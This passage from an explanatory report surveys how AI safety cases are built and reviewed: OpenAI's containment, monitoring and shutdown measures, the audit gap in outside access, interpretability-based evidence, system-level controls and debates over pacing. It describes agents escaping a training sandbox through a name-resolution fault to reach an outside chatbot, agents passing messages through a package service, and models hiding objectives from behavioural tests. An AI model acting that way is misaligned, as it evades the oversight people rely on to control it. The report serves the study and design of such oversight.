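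Much of this is debugging evidence. The recall requirement is useful because it makes the developer measure what the monitor misses, but it covers only known kinds of misbehaviour. A monitor could catch 99% of recorded sandbox escapes, yet nobody may have thought to test whether it detects agents passing messages through a package service.

The guidelines also require a member of another team to look for flaws in the argument, estimate the risk independently and write a dissent report, to which the training team must respond. Senior leaders, including a research leader, the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and each can veto the run. Auditors must have enough access to check whether the case is valid. The company must also have a plan to pause all affected runs at once if someone later discovers a problem that could invalidate the case, such as a new security hole.

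A dissent report resembles the review of DeepMind's case, except that its author works for the company and can see internal evidence. The author can ask about an undocumented tool right away, but may share the team's assumptions or hesitate to block a colleague's project. An outside reviewer is freer to object but may not know that the tool exists.

### What OpenAI says is in place

When OpenAI published the September guidelines, it was still putting them into practice. On November 18 it described its current safeguards in *Managing frontier AI risk*. A detailed account appears in a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

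A model and its safeguards need a safety review before the model moves from research to internal use, and again before external release. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on containment and monitoring, because it doesn't think alignment alone can yet prevent harm. It trains frontier models without internet access, and teams of its strongest models keep trying to break out.

Before employees can use a model outside the sandbox, OpenAI tests its alignment and how easy it is to monitor. Some tests check for particular failures, such as getting around a security restriction. Others replay records of employees' work with Codex, the company's coding tool, to measure how the model tends to behave. The replays can be better evidence about internal use because they start from real tasks. They are less informative about public use, where tasks are more varied and may include deliberate attempts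 to cause harm. OpenAI runs more tests before a public release, and outside testers also examine its most capable models.

A September incident illustrates how the monitoring works. During a training task that involved searching, an agent found a fault in the system that translates internet names into addresses and used it to send questions to an outside chatbot. The monitor detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began to investigate three minutes later. OpenAI stopped the work after two and a half hours. It then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1 and added two independent barriers.

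OpenAI can now stop the output of a research job within 35 seconds of an order. This doesn't include the time people take to decide, but the system also stops a job automatically if it detects that a model has reached the internet.

The September detection shows that the monitor can catch this kind of escape. To measure its sensitivity, OpenAI would need to stage a varied set of escapes without telling the people who run the monitor.

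### The audit gap

Outsiders who want to make such checks often lack the access. Seth and Sankarapu call the difference between the access that a rule's evidence presupposes and the access that independent reviewers can get the audit gap. They use a scale of five levels:

behaviour < documents < partial internal access < full internal access < access embedded in the state

There is a gap if a rule presupposes a higher level of access to a model than outside evaluators routinely get. For instance, a rule might call for checking whether a model has hidden objectives, which would require access to its activations, when evaluators can only send it prompts.

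They compiled an inventory of 21 laws, guidelines and other policy documents and examined seven closely. They found that none of the seven gave reviewers the access needed to check all its claims, and rated California's SB 53, a law on catastrophic risks from advanced AI, among the worst because it relies on claims about dangerous abilities that outsiders can't check with their current access. An earlier bill, which the governor vetoed, would have required third-party safety determinations.

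The ratings involve judgement, because Seth and Sankarapu had to decide what access an outsider ought to have. They checked only four of the 21 entries against the original legal texts. They also distinguish what the law requires from what anyone can verify. A company may comply fully by submitting its own documents, even if outsiders cannot test its main claim.

Lehane (2026), OpenAI's head of global affairs, announced in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that the company backs two California bills on outside assessment of AI. One would set up a process for designating qualified organisations to assess AI risks, and the other would set rules on registration, independence and transparency for AI auditors. Lehane would prefer a federal requirement.

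*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's seven principles for how assessors should work include time to fix problems before the findings are published. This protects users if the problem is a security hole that others could exploit. But once the company has changed the system, earlier tests that found no problems no longer describe the version on sale, so the assessor needs time to test the repaired version.

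### Adding evidence from inside the model

Researchers disagree about how to make the evidence in these cases stronger. Seth and Sankarapu want laws to limit how much weight behavioural evidence can carry, and want outside evaluators to examine the inside of the model as well. They propose a pilot in which the developer makes a claim such as "the model reliably refuses to give detailed help with making biological weapons". An independent evaluator would then try to reproduce three results in addition to the usual refusal rates:

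- A probe predicts from the model's activations whether a prompt calls for a refusal.
- Disabling particular components of the model sharply reduces its refusals, which is evidence that those components cause them.
- A comparison of the model before and after safety training shows that the mechanism appeared during that training.

An independent body would set minimum scores in advance. The evaluator would have a fixed amount of computing time to run the checks in a secure environment that keeps the model's weights sealed, and would publish the outcome even if the checks failed.

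This would let outsiders look for traces of a property that a model hides in every behavioural test. Using three kinds of evidence also makes it harder for a developer to pass a review by training the model to satisfy just one.

However, the pilot only partly addresses the problem that motivates it. It requires claims that an evaluator can decide using held-out examples. Claims about refusals meet this requirement, but nobody has a reliable set of examples of models with no hidden objective. The pilot also requires the probe to have an AUROC of at least 0.95, but a probe can exceed that and still catch nothing at a 1% false-positive rate. Finally, all three results could miss the same fault.

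Seth and Sankarapu accept that internal evidence might become just as fragile as behavioural evidence. If the pilot can't produce reliable evidence, they think governments should narrow the claims they ask developers to prove. Seth and Sankarapu also consider probes and smaller experiments feasible on models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, but secure environments can't yet run the full set of checks on models with more than 405 billion without prohibitive cost.

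### Assuring the whole system

Bloomfield and Rushby would instead base the safety case on simpler components around the model. CrowdStrike's outage is a useful example because the same safeguards apply whether a bad update comes from a person, a careless model or a scheming one. A company could send each update to a few machines first and have a simple program halt the release if they crash. The safety case would then need evidence that the program works and that nobody can bypass it, but it wouldn't need to establish what the model intended.

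This is harder when a model does many kinds of work. A simple program can recognise a crashed computer, but not every misleading research result or subtle flaw in safety code. Human reviewers can catch some of what software misses, although they have the weaknesses described in the second counter-case. The barriers can also fail, as OpenAI's did in July.

Seth and Sankarapu see control of the system and evidence about the model as complementary. Controls limit the damage as long as they work, whatever the model is like. Internal evidence could help a reviewer judge how strongly the model is likely to resist them.

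### Closer adherence to safety engineering

Feakins and colleagues at the University of York want AI safety cases to follow established engineering practice more closely. The review of DeepMind's case is good evidence for this view. The reviewers asked for a definition of severe harm, a description of the system, a list of hazards and an account of who would use the model. These are routine requests in safety engineering, and meeting them requires no breakthrough in interpretability.

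A doctoral student in York's safety assurance community is less sure that the methods will transfer. Long (2026), in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*, explains that engineers begin by drawing a boundary around the system they are responsible for. They miss risks if the boundary is too small and have to answer for things they can't control if it is too large. They then specify the conditions in which the system will operate, usually considering intended use rather than deliberate attacks.

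Long argues that applying these steps to a highly capable AI immediately raises unsolved scientific questions from agent foundations, the theoretical study of what agents are and how they reason. The July incident shows why drawing the boundary is difficult. Engineers could reasonably have treated the package service as part of the surroundings until the agents used it to communicate. Under standard practice, a developer would still write down where the boundary is so that a reviewer can challenge it, but this may not be enough to identify where a capable model will find a way across.

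### Publishing the evidence first

Ajeya Cotra argued in September 2026 that the first requirement is for the underlying evidence to be public. Because DeepMind published its safety case, people outside the company could compare the wording of a claim with the test behind it, look up the cited research and look for historical counter-examples. If the company had reported only that the model "lacked dangerous scheming abilities", they would have had much less to examine.

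But publishing some evidence would help attackers, and publishing a test can spoil it because later models may train on the answers. Barrett and colleagues suggest that a developer should at least disclose that confidential evidence exists, explain its role in the argument and let trusted reviewers examine it. They also recognise that public criticism might discourage companies from publishing their next case.

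### Whether a safety case should decide

All these proposals assume that better safety cases would lead to better decisions. Westover (2026) disputes this in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*. Under the plan Westover criticises, a company must convince outside auditors before it releases a model, and halt development until it has addressed their concerns.

Westover argues that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Auditors would have to rely on unprincipled judgements under heavy commercial pressure, and could end up approving dangerous models. Westover also compares the plan's focus on releases to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge, because someone could steal a dangerous model, or the methods for building it, before any release.

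Westover would prefer to slow development now, for example by limiting the computing power companies spend on AI research or by requiring them to wait six months before using new models in that research. A regulator could check compliance with either rule without deciding whether a model was scheming. The extra time could be used to improve security and develop a proper science of risk assessment.

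A fixed limit would hold back harmless work along with dangerous work, and Westover acknowledges that pausing for too long could delay AI's benefits or let an adversary get ahead. It also includes no rule for when to lift it. To decide that, someone would have to judge whether the next model was safe enough, and would need the kind of evidence that DeepMind's reviewers found too weak.
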